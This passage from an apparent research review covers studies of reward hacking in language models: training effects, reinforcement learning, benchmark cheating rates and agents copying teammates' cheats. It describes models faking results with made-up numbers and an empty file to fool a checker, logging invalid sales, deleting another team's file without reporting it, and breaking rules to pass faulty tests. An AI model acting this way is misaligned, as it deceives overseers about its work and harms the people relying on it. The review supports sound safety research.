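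This fits how imitation works. Every example here showed cheating in response to a request to cheat, so the examples did little to teach the model to cheat on ordinary requests. The share of cheating in the data was 100% with and without the added sentence, so it could not by itself have predicted what the model would do.

The method was sensitive to small changes in wording. In a related experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. The study also didn't test any share of gaming between zero and half of the training data. The share in most training data is probably far below half, and these results cannot show what a share of 1% would do.

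### Reinforcement learning on the same pretraining

Two models with the same pretraining can cheat at very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on long computer tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, come from the same pretrained model, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 took a forbidden shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

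In one case R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. The program that would check its work looked only for numbers and a file. After reading that program, R1-Zero supplied made-up numbers and an empty file. The result was much like a fabricated experiment, but differences in pretraining data cannot explain why R1-Zero cheated so much more than V3.

The comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning added. Thaman calls it observational because the two models differ in all of their post-training. Nobody tested the shared pretrained model on these tasks, so some of the gap may exist because training on example answers made V3 more honest than that model.

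Pretraining may still have supplied the shortcuts that reinforcement learning then made more common. By the *p*/*q* bound for quantilizers, selecting the top 4.3% of V3's attempts could raise their rate from 0.6% to as much as 13.9%, though reinforcement learning works differently from a quantilizer.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one of its eight tests, a sales agent could reach its quarterly quota only by logging an invalid sale, a choice similar to the one Wells Fargo's bankers faced. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. On average, it roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the reinforcement learning involved code.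 Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some models struggled with the more complicated tasks before the training and so could not game them.

The documents in Hu's experiment raised XL's rate by 94%, which falls within the same range. Realistic post-training then removed most of that effect, whereas the increases from reinforcement learning were present in models that developers had released. The tests also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, for models that people use, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases cheating is better than the evidence that reading about cheating does.

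Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of other tests. The behaviour that training rewards seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

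Finished models differ even more than the two DeepSeek models do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate mentioned in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

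Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, so a low average can hide a weakness in a particular kind of task. The definition of cheating is also broad. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. That crosses a boundary but is not quite the same as faking a test result.

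As with Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, the scores do not show why the models differ. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and treats its rates as minimum estimates because its automated monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI attributes much of the cheating to the specific techniques developers use in training, not just to the models' ability.

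### Agents that see a teammate cheat

A model can also pick up cheating from text it reads while it works, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could see a record of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

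One example was usually enough. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is high because the team instructions included a sentence stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

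Vaid considers whether agents copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them a method that works, since every honest solution failed the faulty test. Both probably contribute. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance had some effect. But 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, which suggests that they also learned the method. A spam label on a bad pull request might likewise reduce imitation without preventing it.

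Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The effect of seeing a cheat lasted within a conversation. 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

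Vaid's experiments show that some already-trained models respond strongly to examples of cheating. The agents' weights were fixed, so the experiments do not show what training on the same records would do. An agent working in an office's shared files could come across human examples as well as other agents' code, but Vaid did not test human examples.

### Varying records of human gaming

None of these experiments changed how much a model's training text covered people gaming metrics. The synthetic documents were about AI systems, and other AI systems wrote them. Tice's filter removed web text that discussed AI. The cheating answers that Wichers and colleagues used were code written to pass a test, not records of human misconduct.

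Wichers and colleagues came closest in another experiment, where they fine-tuned a model on about 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, so the model learned from real records of bad behaviour. Adding a request for a mean reply to the training prompts made the model less toxic afterwards when prompts didn't include that request. But the replies were examples of rudeness, not gaming, and the researchers did not vary the share of toxic replies.

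Human records could have a smaller or larger effect than text about AI. A story about an AI may influence a model acting as an AI assistant more than a story about a teacher in Atlanta would. But human records can contain demonstrations of gaming as well as descriptions of it. Guessing the effect from the existing experiments is risky, especially since the bad examples in two of them sometimes led to better behaviour.

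An experiment could settle this by giving copies of one pretrained model equal amounts of different text:

- accounts of people gaming a measure;
- the same accounts with AI systems in place of the people;
- records of the gaming itself, such as logs of schedulers entering false dates;
- records of honest work in the same jobs.

The first two versions would show whether it matters who does the gaming, and the last two would show what demonstrations add. Researchers could vary the share of gaming in the records from 0.1% to 10% and test each model before and after post-training. Pretraining every copy from scratch would be expensive, as each of Tice's runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. But in that study, adding good examples only in the last 1% of training achieved most of the benefit, so a late addition might be enough.

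The number of test problems would depend on how common the cheating was. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent attempts. A change from 4.7% to 9.1%, as in XL, needs about 520. A change from 0.02% to 0.09%, as in Haiku's test overwriting, needs about 17,600. More attempts would not reveal how much the result varied between training runs, and Jose and Stastny's scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with identical documents. Each version of the text would therefore need several separately trained models.
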